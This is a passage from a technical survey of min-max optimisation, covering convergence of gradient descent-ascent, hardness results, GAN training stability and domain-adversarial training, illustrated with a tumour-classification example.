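The endpoint is a θ at which Φ is nearly flat. Ha reports that all existing proofs of convergence from any starting point use a ratio of order κ². Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that, close to a solution, a ratio of order κ is enough and a smaller one can fail. Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that no first-order method in a broad standard class can always finish in fewer than about √κ ℓΔ/ε² steps. More elaborate methods reach this bound up to logarithmic factors. With κ = 100, the κ-dependent factor in the number of steps is 10,000 for GDA and 10 for the best methods. For an adversary that shifts data, strong concavity usually has to come from a penalty on the size of the shift.

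The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is weaker. It requires, for every θ and ψ,

½‖∇ψ L(θ, ψ)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(θ) − L(θ, ψ))

Under this condition, the adversary's gradient is zero only at the worst case, so gradient ascent can't get stuck anywhere else. The condition can hold even when the adversary's gain isn't concave, as with −(y² + 3 sin² y).

Ha proved that for this class GDA needs at least order κ²ℓΔ/ε² steps in the worst case, whatever fixed ratio and non-increasing step sizes are chosen. With a ratio of smaller order than κ², GDA may fail to reach a stationary point even with exact gradients. Beyond κ², a larger ratio only slows the learner down, because the lower bound grows in proportion to ρ. Smoothed-AGDA, a variant that pulls the learner towards a slow-moving average of its own past parameters, needs only order κℓΔ/ε² steps up to logarithmic factors, and Pan and Li (2026) proved that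 this is the best possible order for first-order methods. Its advantage grows when the gradients come from random batches, because the noise adds a term of order κ⁴/ε⁴ for GDA and κ²/ε⁴ for Smoothed-AGDA, a difference of a factor of 10,000 when κ = 100.

An adversary that chooses weights over training hospitals has neither property, because its expected loss is linear in the weights. That makes it merely concave. Several sets of weights may then be equally bad for the learner, and Φ can have corners. The smoothed version of Φ that theorists use in that case is its Moreau envelope:

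min over θ′ of Φ(θ′) + ℓ‖θ′ − θ‖²

If the envelope's gradient at θ is at most ε, then a point within ε/(2ℓ) of θ is nearly stationary for Φ itself.

A small penalty turns this case into the strongly concave one. Suppose the adversary's choices include the origin and no two are more than D apart. Subtracting (μ/2)‖ψ‖² from the loss, with μ = ε²/(ℓD²), then changes the loss by at most ε²/(2ℓ), which is too little to matter at accuracy ε, and makes κ equal to ℓ²D²/ε². Substituting this κ into √κ ℓΔ/ε² gives ℓ²DΔ/ε³ for the best methods. For GDA on the penalised loss, the same substitution gives a step-size ratio of order 1/ε⁴ and a step count of order 1/ε⁶.

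Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, showed that the 1/ε³ rate is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. They built a new hard loss because letting μ shrink in the older lower bound would move the adversary's best replies outside the bounded set. With noisy gradients the best rate is 1/ε⁶, so a tenfold gain in accuracy can take a million times as many gradients.

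| Adversary's side of the loss | Point that the theory guarantees | GDA: steps | GDA: step-size ratio | Lower bound, which the best known methods match up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Nearly stationary for Φ | κ²/ε² | κ² from any start; near a solution, below order κ can fail | √κ/ε² |
| PL | Nearly stationary for Φ | κ²/ε², and no fewer in the worst case | κ²; smaller can fail | κ/ε² |
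| Concave, bounded choices | Nearly stationary for the smoothed Φ | 1/ε⁶ with a small penalty | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε³ |
| Unrestricted | None in general | None in general | None in general | No polynomial-time algorithm for local equilibria unless PPAD = P |

The table is for exact gradients and leaves out ℓ, Δ and D. A developer who wants to use it faces two problems even when the adversary's problem is easy to solve.

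Nobody knows κ for a real network, so the developer has to find the ratio of the two players' step sizes by trial and error. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Updates for the Win*, cite evidence that training with ordinary adaptive step sizes, which adjust each player separately, can fail to converge unless the initial ratio is right. Their method divides the learner's step by the larger of the two players' accumulated gradients, so the learner slows down while the adversary is still moving fast. They prove that this method reaches the best-known convergence rate in the number of steps without knowledge of κ, and in their experiments it was much less sensitive to the initial step size. The proof covers only problems where the adversary's objective is strongly concave.

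The other problem is that many networks are not smooth, because they use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a corner at zero. Earlier theory of GDA for losses with corners assumed weak convexity, meaning that the loss becomes convex after adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖². Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, point out that this assumption can fail for ReLU networks. For example, the single-unit loss (1 − max(0, w))² is flat for negative w but has a slope of −2 just above zero. Adding a multiple of w² doesn't remove this sudden drop in slope, so the loss is not weakly convex.

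Shi and Luo do not assume weak convexity, but the number of steps their single-loop method needs grows with the cube of the total number of parameters. For 10 million parameters, that factor alone is 10²¹. Gao and Liu address a milder failure, in which the loss has no corners but its gradient can change faster where the gradient is large. They make every learner step the same length, which brings the requirement back to roughly 1/ε⁴ noisy gradients with high probability, provided that the loss is strongly concave in the adversary's variables and the adversary starts close to its best reply.

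### An adversary with no such structure

There is no reason to expect an image generator to be concave or PL in its weights. Maximising a nonconcave function is NP-hard in general, so even evaluating Φ at a single θ can be intractable. One alternative is to sample many adversary choices and take the worst. Luo and colleagues note that the error is then proportional to the largest gap between any possible choice and the nearest sample. In ten dimensions, halving that gap takes about a thousand times as many samples. They make the error proportional to the square of the gap by adding to each sample an estimate of how much the adversary could gain nearby. Halving the error in ten dimensions then takes only about 32 times as many samples, but the method is still impractical for a generator with a million parameters.

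A less ambitious aim is a local equilibrium, a pair at which neither player's gradient offers an improvement of more than ε anywhere in its set. Every fixed point of GDA is one. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that for smooth losses with linear constraints such approximate points always exist if the approximation is coarse enough, but that finding one is PPAD-complete. (For global min-max points, even deciding whether an approximate one exists is NP-hard.)

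PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, a computer program gives the previous and next node for each node in an enormous collection of paths. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another end, which must exist, but following the path may take exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is equally hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't depend on the conjecture that no such algorithm exists, for algorithms that can only query the loss and its gradient at chosen points. In minimisation, by contrast, projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in the same setting with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε.

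The original theorem applied only to games with coupled constraints, in which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Robust training usually has no such coupling, because the developer fixes the limits on the network's weights and the ambiguity set separately. The proof also relied heavily on the coupling. The loss has the form F(x)·(x − y), for a function F chosen to make the problem hard, and the constraint keeps x and y nearly equal. The gradient in y is −F(x), and the gradient in x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y, which the constraint makes negligible. Both players' conditions then reduce to a single problem about F that is already known to be hard.

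*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear loss when the players' constraints are coupled. The hardness depends on the coupling, because a bilinear loss is linear in y and, with separate constraints, would fall under the merely concave case, where polynomial-time methods find stationary points of Φ.

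It remained open whether separate constraints for each player would make the problem easy. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) showed that they do not. The problem is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses numbers between 0 and 1, and when 1/ε and the smoothness constants grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. This was difficult to prove because, in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by imitating the other, the other gains by moving away, so the loss alone does not keep x close to y.

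Their construction therefore stores each bit of a logical circuit in the distance between x and y. It makes many copies of each pair and gives each copy a different penalty, so that in some copies the penalty cancels the unwanted term in the gradient. It also embeds a second hard problem in the loss, and any equilibrium that breaks the circuit's logic gives a solution to that problem. In either case, finding an equilibrium means solving a PPAD-hard problem.

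Bernasconi and Castiglioni trace the contrast between GDA and minimisation to GDA's lack of a potential function, a quantity that must fall at every step. In gradient descent with a small enough step size, the loss is such a quantity, so the run must eventually stop making progress.

These theorems are worst-case results. They rule out an efficient algorithm that works on every smooth game, but training a particular network against a particular generator could still be easy.

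### Cycles that attract

Without a potential function, a training run can cycle forever, as alternating gradient descent-ascent (GDA) does on the objective xy. Nonconcave games can be worse because standard methods can be drawn into limit cycles, which are loops that contain no solution (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2021, cited in Ha).

A small change to xy is enough to produce one:

xy + 0.1(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

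The robust choice is x = 0, and the adversary's best replies to it are y = 1 and y = −1. The added term pushes the pair outwards when it is near the origin and pulls it back when it is far away. With η = 0.01, simultaneous GDA ends up on a loop about 1.2 from the origin from almost any moderate starting point. Extragradient, which stopped the cycling on xy, also ends up on a loop, about 1.1 from the origin. Neither loop passes through the origin, which is the only point where both gradients are zero.

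With two time scales, the learner's swing shrinks towards ±0.04 as the adversary gets faster relative to the learner, but it never shrinks to zero. A fast adversary has time to settle at the local maximum near y = 1 while x drifts downwards. At about x = −0.04 that maximum disappears and y jumps to the other side. x then drifts back up until the local maximum on that side disappears too.

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, get rid of cycles by changing the problem. No real adversary can find the exact worst case, so their adversary runs one or more specific algorithms, such as 20 steps of gradient ascent from a fresh start, and keeps the best result. The learner minimises its loss against that result and differentiates through the ascent steps, so its gradient includes how a change in θ would alter the adversary's result.

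This turns the game back into a minimisation problem, and the learner finds a nearly stationary point of the new objective within order 1/ε⁴ gradient computations. The learner cannot cycle because its progress is almost monotonic.

The guarantee covers only the algorithms available to the adversary, and it weakens as those algorithms get stronger. The bound depends on how sharply the adversary's output can change with θ. When the adversary takes T ascent steps of size η on a loss with smoothness ℓ, this sensitivity can be as large as (1 + ηℓ)ᵀ − 1. With ηℓ = 0.1, that is about 6 for 20 steps and almost 14,000 for 100.

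### Convexity in the outputs

Another reply to the hardness results is that networks have more structure than arbitrary functions. The usual training losses are convex in a network's outputs, though not in its weights. In the two-weight example, the output is p = w₁w₂ and the loss is (p − 1)², which is a parabola in p. A game has hidden convexity if it is convex-concave in the outputs of the two players' networks and fails to be so in their weights only because the map from weights to outputs is nonlinear.

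This structure can supply the PL condition. The squared gradient of (w₁w₂ − 1)² with respect to the weights is

4(w₁² + w₂²)(w₁w₂ − 1)²

or 4(w₁² + w₂²) times the loss. As long as w₁² + w₂² stays above some positive number, the gradient cannot vanish before the loss does. At (0, 0), the average that caused trouble earlier, the factor is zero and the condition fails.

For larger networks, the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights) plays the same role. Its smallest singular value, σ, measures how strongly the weights can move the outputs in the least responsive direction. If the loss is μ-strongly convex in the outputs, it satisfies the PL condition in the weights with constant μσ². When the PL condition holds for both players, stationary points, saddle points and global minimax points coincide, so a run that reaches a zero gradient has solved the game.

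In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that σ stays away from zero in very wide networks with one hidden layer. They use alternating GDA because simultaneous GDA can diverge even on games that satisfy the PL condition for both players.

1. With random Gaussian starting weights and enough hidden units, both players' σ is large at the start, with high probability.
2. The Jacobian changes smoothly, so σ cannot fall by more than half within a certain distance R of the starting weights.
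3. While σ holds up, so does the PL condition, and the steps of alternating GDA shrink geometrically. Their total length is therefore finite, and it depends on how far the starting pair is from equilibrium.
4. Extra width makes this total smaller than R. The run never leaves the region where the condition holds, and it converges to a saddle point exponentially fast.

The adversary's step size in this proof is 1/ℓ and the learner's is μ²/(18ℓ³), where μ is now the adversary's PL constant. Their ratio is 18κ², the same order as in Ha's analysis. With κ = 100, the adversary's step size would be 180,000 times the learner's.

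The width requirement is the clearest gap between the theorem and practice. For n training examples with d input numbers each, the hidden layer needs on the order of n³/d units, multiplied by the square of the curvature constant and by some logarithmic factors. If the tumour network trains on 100,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels in three colours, then d = 27,648. Leaving out the other factors, the hidden layer would need about 36 billion units, and the first layer alone would have n³ = 10¹⁵ weights. The comparable requirement for ordinary minimisation grows only in proportion to n.

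Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that width guarantees convergence partly by ensuring that the starting weights are already fairly close to an equilibrium. If the weights have to move far, as one might expect when the adversary's data differ greatly from the training set, they could leave the region where σ is under control. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that in real architectures σ often does collapse during training, and that computing it at each step is impractical.

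*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* compares its setup with common practice. Gaussian starting weights are close to what developers use. Alternating GDA is less typical, because many developers let the adversary take several steps for each learner step. The biggest difference is depth, since the theorem covers a single fully connected hidden layer, while practical networks have many layers of fixed width, often convolutional. The theorem also requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU but allows close substitutes such as GELU.

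A companion theorem covers fixed networks with random weights, where both players optimise their inputs. This looks closer to an attack on a trained classifier, except that a trained classifier's weights are not random.

The main theorem assumes that a saddle point exists, and the paper defends this assumption in two ways. The first is that a saddle point exists in a GAN if the generator can match the data exactly, but the adversary in robust training is not trained to match the data. The second is that bounded weights would guarantee a saddle point through the classical minimax theorems. Boundedness is not enough, since the sine game on the range from 0 to 2π is bounded and has no saddle point. The theorems also require each player's set of possible outputs to be convex, which is not guaranteed for a network of fixed size.

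Finally, the theorem requires the coupling between the players to be bilinear in the two networks' outputs on fixed data. An adversary that reweights patches does not quite meet this requirement, because it multiplies the loss on each patch by a weight, and the product is linear in the weight but not in the learner's output. That game can still be convex-concave in the outputs, so a similar theorem may well be possible. An adversary that generates images is a harder case because the images pass through the learner's network, and the loss is then generally not concave in the image, let alone in the generator's weights. Hidden convexity in this form does not cover such an adversary, and theorems for particular generators need their own assumptions.

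## Cycling and collapse in GAN-style training, and the methods that reduce them

No general theorem covers games in which one player is an image generator, but work on GANs shows what tends to go wrong in them. In a GAN the generator minimises the loss and the discriminator maximises it, so here θ stands for the generator's parameters and ψ for the discriminator's. In robust training the generator maximises the loss instead, and some GAN remedies then no longer work or are no longer justified.

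### Reading stability from the Jacobian

Most GAN theory asks only whether training that is already near a solution will reach it. Write z for the pair (θ, ψ) and v(z) for the joint update direction, which is −∇θ L for the generator and +∇ψ L for the discriminator. Simultaneous GDA is then

z′ = z + ηv(z)

The direction v is zero at a solution z*. At a nearby point z* + d, v is approximately Jd, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of v at z*. Each step therefore turns a small disturbance d into approximately (I + ηJ)d, and the disturbance shrinks to zero over repeated steps if every eigenvalue of I + ηJ has magnitude below 1.

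An eigenvalue a + bi of J contributes a factor of 1 + η(a + bi), whose squared size is (1 + ηa)² + η²b². The real part a pulls the pair inwards if it is negative, and the imaginary part b makes it rotate. The squared size is below 1 exactly when a is negative and

η < −2a/(a² + b²)

In ordinary minimisation the Jacobian J is symmetric, so the imaginary part b of each eigenvalue is zero. In a game, each player's gradient depends on the other's parameters with opposite signs, which produces rotation. When the rotation is strong and the real part a is only slightly negative, the step size η must be very small. With a = −0.01, the limit on η is about 0.02 for b = 1 and 0.0002 for b = 10. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger found eigenvalues of this kind in 2017 when they trained GANs on a ring of narrow clusters of points.

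### The Dirac-GAN

A year later Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two parameters. In their Dirac-GAN every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives each point x the score ψx, where a high score means "fake". The loss is

L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

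The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat. Since f′(0) = 1/2, the Jacobian there has rows (0, −1/2) and (1/2, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±i/2. Their real parts are zero, so the players are not drawn towards the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium the loss is θψ/2 plus a constant. This is the same form as the game xy, so simultaneous GDA again spirals outwards and alternating GDA again circles.

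The generator circles the data because the discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator arrives. The slope keeps growing while the generator is away from the data and drives it back, so the generator overshoots, and the discriminator then has to reverse its slope. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data gets pushed off it if the discriminator has any slope, because no term in the loss favors a flat discriminator.

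A gradient penalty supplies that reward. The version known as R₁ subtracts γ/2 times the average squared gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input, measured on real data. In the Dirac-GAN this gradient is ψ everywhere, so the penalty is γψ²/2. The Jacobian's second row becomes (1/2, −γ) and its eigenvalues are

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues of J | Largest factor per step at η = 0.1 |
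|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | 1.001 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.4i | 0.971 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 0.950 |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | 0.995 |

After 100 steps with γ = 0.6, a generator and discriminator that started near the equilibrium are less than a tenth of their original distance from it. Without the penalty, they are about 13% further away than at the start. The rotation disappears at γ = 1, and increasing the penalty beyond that slows convergence because a nearly flat discriminator hardly moves the generator. The penalty applies only to the discriminator, but the generator also converges because each player's gradient depends on the other's position. The stain game with mixtures converged for the same reason, although there the curvature was on the learner's side.

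Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to neural networks. They proved that GDA with small enough steps converges at a linear rate from any start close enough to an equilibrium if it uses either R₁ or R₂, which measures the same gradient on generated data. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from them. In tests on four two-dimensional datasets, both penalties did slightly better than unregularised training. The difference was bigger on large image datasets, where unregularised runs soon collapsed, while R₁ allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

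In a GAN, this remedy leaves the solution unchanged, because the discriminator is flat at the equilibrium and the penalty there is zero. Robust training has no such penalty. The maximising player is now the generator, so the corresponding damping has to penalise the generator. Because the worst-case data differ from the training data, a penalty that holds the generator near the training data stabilises the game but also moves its solution, as it did in the stain game. The developer could instead flatten the learner's loss with respect to its input. This makes the learner less sensitive to small changes in an image, which may be welcome, but it also changes the objective.

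### When the generator's gradient vanishes

A generator can also stop at a distribution that doesn't match the data's. In theory, the developer should train the discriminator fully before every generator step, because the generator then descends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much its distribution differs from the data's. In practice this fails, and *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why.

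A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a colour patch of 96 by 96 pixels can reach only a thin surface in a space of 27,648 dimensions. Real images also seem to lie close to thin surfaces. Unless two such surfaces line up exactly, they overlap in a negligible part at most, even when they are very close together. Some discriminator then separates real from generated images perfectly, and its output is constant around almost every one of them, so the generator gets no direction from it. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the discriminator is within ε of this perfect one, in both value and slope, the generator's gradient is shorter than

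Mε/(1 − ε)

where M bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. Improving the discriminator from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.001 cuts the bound from 0.11M to 0.001M.

They also trained an early convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images looked good. The Dirac-GAN shows the same effect. With the generator at θ = 1, its gradient has size ψ/(1 + exp(ψ)). This is 0.27 at ψ = 1 and 0.0005 at ψ = 10, so the generator learns less from the more confident discriminator.

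The original GAN paper offered a second generator loss that does not flatten out in this way, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that it made the updates unstable. They proposed adding noise to both the real and the generated images, which makes the two distributions overlap. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) explains that the divergence between the noisy distributions gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the original ones, and that the developer can reduce the noise during training. Noise also helps the training dynamics. In the Dirac-GAN, Gaussian noise of variance σ² gives eigenvalues with a real part of −σ²/4, as long as σ² is no more than 2.

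A generator trained to find a learner's weaknesses climbs the learner's loss directly, so its samples don't need to overlap with another distribution for it to get a gradient. The gradient vanishes when the learner is confidently right about everything the generator currently produces. With the usual logarithmic loss, when the learner's log-odds for the correct label are 10, the slope of the loss with respect to those log-odds is only about 0.00005 in magnitude. The generator then barely moves, although the learner may still fail on images that the generator has never reached. A stalled generator and a robust learner look the same on a training plot. Restarting the generator from new weights against the frozen learner takes little compute and can tell them apart.

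The geometry matters again if the developer uses a divergence to keep the generator close to the training data. Arjovsky and Bottou show that when two distributions lie on surfaces that do not line up, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, however close the surfaces are. A penalty built on either divergence therefore gives the generator no useful gradient back toward the data. The Wasserstein distance does provide one because it shrinks as the distributions get closer. For example, the distance between a point mass at 0 and one at θ is |θ|.

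### Mode collapse

A GAN generator suffers from mode collapse when it produces only a few kinds of image, and from mode dropping when it leaves out some of the kinds in the data. Many papers use the terms interchangeably. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the standard loss, which scores real and generated images separately. If one boundary divides all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can lower its loss by moving every output just across that boundary, and the loss gives it no incentive to spread them out. The paper cites a proof by Sun and colleagues that the standard loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind.

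Collapse is always a failure in a GAN, which is meant to copy varied data, but in robust training it can be a correct solution of the inner maximisation. The expected loss is linear in the distribution, so against a fixed learner no mixture of images produces a higher expected loss than the single worst kind. The learner then adapts to that kind and gets worse on the others. In the stain game, a collapsed generator cannot supply the equal mixture of pale and dark slides that gives the right answer, so the generator and learner can keep moving from one end of the scale to the other indefinitely.

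The algorithmic adversary of Fiez and colleagues avoids one part of this problem. It restarts at every learner step, so it does not keep exploiting a weakness that the learner has already repaired. But the learner still trains only on the single best attempt, so nothing makes the adversary's outputs diverse.

### Limits on the slope, averages and the order of updates

Several popular remedies limit the discriminator's slope instead of pushing it to zero. A Wasserstein GAN does this so that the discriminator's score estimates the Wasserstein distance. In the Dirac-GAN with a limit of 1, the best slope is 1 or −1, depending on which side of the data the generator is on, and it jumps whenever the generator crosses over. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with a fixed step size and a fixed number of discriminator steps generally doesn't converge on this example. A later variant, WGAN-GP,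 replaces the limit with a penalty for slopes whose size differs from 1. It also fails to converge here, because the discriminator's slope is still nonzero when the generator reaches the data, which moves the generator away again. WGAN-GP has still worked well on real images, and Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why.

Spectral normalisation (Miyato et al., 2018) divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This keeps gradients from exploding far from a solution, but it does not make the discriminator flat at the solution. In the Dirac-GAN, for example, the discriminator has a single weight, so its normalised slope is always 1 or −1.

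In robust training, the developer can apply the same limit to the learner. If the learner's loss changes by at most K per unit of distance between images, an adversary confined to a Wasserstein distance of ε can raise the expected loss by at most Kε, whether or not the game converges. This bound is useful only if K is small and the learner still fits its training data, and reducing K makes the data harder to fit.

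Weight averaging changes which network the developer keeps without changing the training dynamics. For example, alternating GDA on the Dirac-GAN with η = 0.1 completes an orbit in about 126 steps. An exponential moving average that keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step ends up circling at about 2% of the orbit's radius, so the average is close to the solution even though the players have not converged. For deep networks, this works only if the weights on the orbit are close enough together for their average to behave like a compromise between them. The two-weight network with solutions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) showed that an average does not always behave this way. Developers average the generator's weights in a GAN but need to average the learner's weights in robust training.

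Changing the order of updates can also help. *Stabilizing GANs Under Limited Resources via Dynamic Machine Ordering* (DeOliveira, 2023) updates the Dirac-GAN's generator only while the discriminator's slope points it towards the data, and otherwise updates the discriminator. With a Wasserstein loss and a step size of 0.1, this brought the generator and discriminator to within about 10⁻²¹ of the solution.

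### Relativistic losses and R3GAN

Another line of work changes the loss. In *The relativistic discriminator*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) trained the discriminator to estimate whether a given real image is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. A GAN trained with a version of this loss that averages over the comparison images could generate plausible 256 × 256 pictures from only 2,011 training images. Jolicoeur-Martineau judged these pictures significantly better than those from WGAN-GP or a standard GAN with spectral normalisation.

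In the paired version, the loss for a real image x and a generated image G(u), where u is the random input, is

f(D(G(u)) − D(x))

The relativistic loss compares generated images with each real image, so the discriminator keeps a boundary near every real image. Huang and colleagues cite a second result by Sun and colleagues, that this loss has no local minima in which the generator drops modes. That result does not guarantee that GDA converges. In the Dirac-GAN, every real point is 0 and D(0) = 0, so the relativistic loss differs from the non-relativistic loss only by a constant, and θ and ψ circle as before. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the unregularised relativistic loss can fail to converge, and that adding R₁ or R₂ restores local convergence.

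Their first experiment tests both parts. It uses StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, and a classifier to count how many kinds the generator produces. With R₁ alone, training diverged early under either loss, and changing the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 100 did not prevent this with the relativistic loss. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss, but the generator produced only 693 kinds with the standard loss and all 1,000 with the relativistic loss.

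These runs show that avoiding divergence and producing varied images, both often called stability, are separate. The penalties stopped the divergence and the loss determined the variety, so a steady run can still miss 307 kinds of image. The runs also show that satisfying the local theorem does not guarantee successful training, since R₁ alone satisfies it and can still fail. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, and a penalty measured only on real images does not stop the discriminator from becoming extremely steep elsewhere. In every failed run, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded.

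The resulting model, R3GAN, discards most of the tricks that developers had added to StyleGAN2, a leading face generator from 2020. The standard measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's features for generated and real images; lower is better. In a short test on faces, Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's tricks, which raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network architecture then lowered it to 7.05. Most of the gain therefore came from the architecture, although they argue that only the stable loss allowed them to change it. After full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 against StyleGAN2's 3.78.

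It covered the data better than earlier GANs did, and about as well as or slightly less well than diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Huang and colleagues did not test it on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text.

Developers of robust models can apply the lesson about penalties more easily than the relativistic loss. That loss produces variety by comparing each generated output with a real example. A generator trained to find the learner's weaknesses has no dataset of weaknesses to use for this comparison. If it uses the training images instead, the loss rewards it for producing images like those the learner already handles.

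### Domain-adversarial training

One GAN-style game addresses distribution shift directly, without generating images. Suppose the developer of the tumour network has labelled slides from the old hospitals and unlabelled slides from the new one. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) uses three networks for this situation. A feature extractor g turns each image into a list of numbers, a label predictor predicts the label from those numbers, and a domain classifier D predicts which hospital the image came from. The feature extractor and label predictor minimise the label error on the labelled slides, and the feature extractor also makes the hospital as hard as possible for D to predict.

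With θ again for the learner (the feature extractor and label predictor) and ψ for the adversary, which is the domain classifier, a common form of the objective is

min over θ of max over ψ of E_old[ℓ(θ; x, y)] + E_old[log D(g(x))] + E_new[log(1 − D(g(x)))]

If the features fully reveal which hospital the data came from, the last two terms can reach 0. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the adversary does best by always outputting 1/2, and the two terms sum to −2 log 2, or about −1.39.

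*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an earlier paper on the same method, showed how to train all three networks at once. It places a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation, so ordinary training code can carry out the adversarial training.

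The justification is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, a classifier's error on the new domain is at most the sum of three terms: its error on the old domain, a measure of how well another classifier can tell the domains apart, and the lowest total error that any single classifier achieves on both domains. Ganin and colleagues estimate the second term as 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of a trained domain classifier. This estimate is 0 when the domain classifier does no better than chance and 1.8 when it is 95% accurate.

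Training cannot measure the last term, because the new slides have no labels, and making the features match can increase it. Suppose tumours make up 50% of the old patches and 80% of the new ones. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both hospitals, any label predictor classifies the same share of patches as tumours in both. A predictor that is always right on the old patches therefore classifies half of the new patches as tumours, and at least 30% of all the new patches are misclassified. The domain classifier is then at chance, which is the goal of the game, but the network is unfit for the new hospital. Domain-adversarial training thus relies on a covariate shift that leaves the mix of labels roughly unchanged, and it prepares the network for one particular hospital whose images the developer already has.

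The method helps when those conditions are closer to holding. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. Averaged over its twelve pairs of styles, a standard network without adaptation correctly classified 46.1% of the images in the new style, and the original domain-adversarial method 57.6%. CDAN, a later version whose domain classifier also uses class information, reached 68.4% in an improved implementation.

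### The optimiser in domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training is sensitive to its step size. In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) attribute this to complex eigenvalues in the Jacobian, which the gradient reversal layer introduces even though the training code looks like minimisation. They treat the three networks as three players and define a solution as a local Nash equilibrium. This is a weaker condition than a two-player equilibrium, because the label predictor and the feature extractor might still gain by moving together. For example, if one player controls x, the other controls y, and both minimise ½(x² + 4xy + y²), neither gains by moving alone from (0, 0), but moving together to (−1, 1) lowers the loss from 0 to −1.

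Near a strict equilibrium, training with infinitely small steps converges. For real steps, Acuna and colleagues derive a limit of −2a/(b² − a²) on η when the rotation b is larger than the pull a, which is almost the same as the exact limit when b is much larger. In their example the critical eigenvalues are about −3 ± 99i, so both formulas require η to be below about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times what its own formula gives.)

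Their remedy is to follow the small-step path more accurately with a Runge-Kutta method. The simplest one takes a trial GDA step and then makes the real step with the average of the gradients at the current and the trial point:

z′ = z + (η/2)[v(z) + v(z + ηv(z))]

Acuna and colleagues conclude that this removes the restriction, but their analysis approximates the update. The exact Jacobian test on the same example gives a step-size limit of about 0.0067. That is eleven times GDA's limit, which more than makes up for computing two gradients per step, but the step size still needs tuning. Extragradient has a higher limit on this example, about 0.01, yet it did worst in their experiment on handwritten digits, where it failed to train with steps above 0.006. The local theory does not explain that result.

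On VisDA-2017, where a network learns from computer-rendered objects and has to recognise photographs, the Runge-Kutta method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a stronger domain-adversarial loss, it raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.4% in 10,500 steps instead of 29,500. Each step took less than twice as long, so training was still faster overall. Part of the first gain may come from other changes, because Acuna and colleagues increased the batch size along with the step size. In the digit experiments, they chose each optimiser's settings by its accuracy on the new domain. This is common in the field, but it requires labels from that domain, which the developer of the tumour network would not have.

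### Which part of the loss to smooth

Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, measured the sharpness of the labelled part of the loss by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. As this eigenvalue rose during training, accuracy on the new domain became erratic and fell. Plain stochastic gradient descent found flatter solutions than Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and did better on the new domain.

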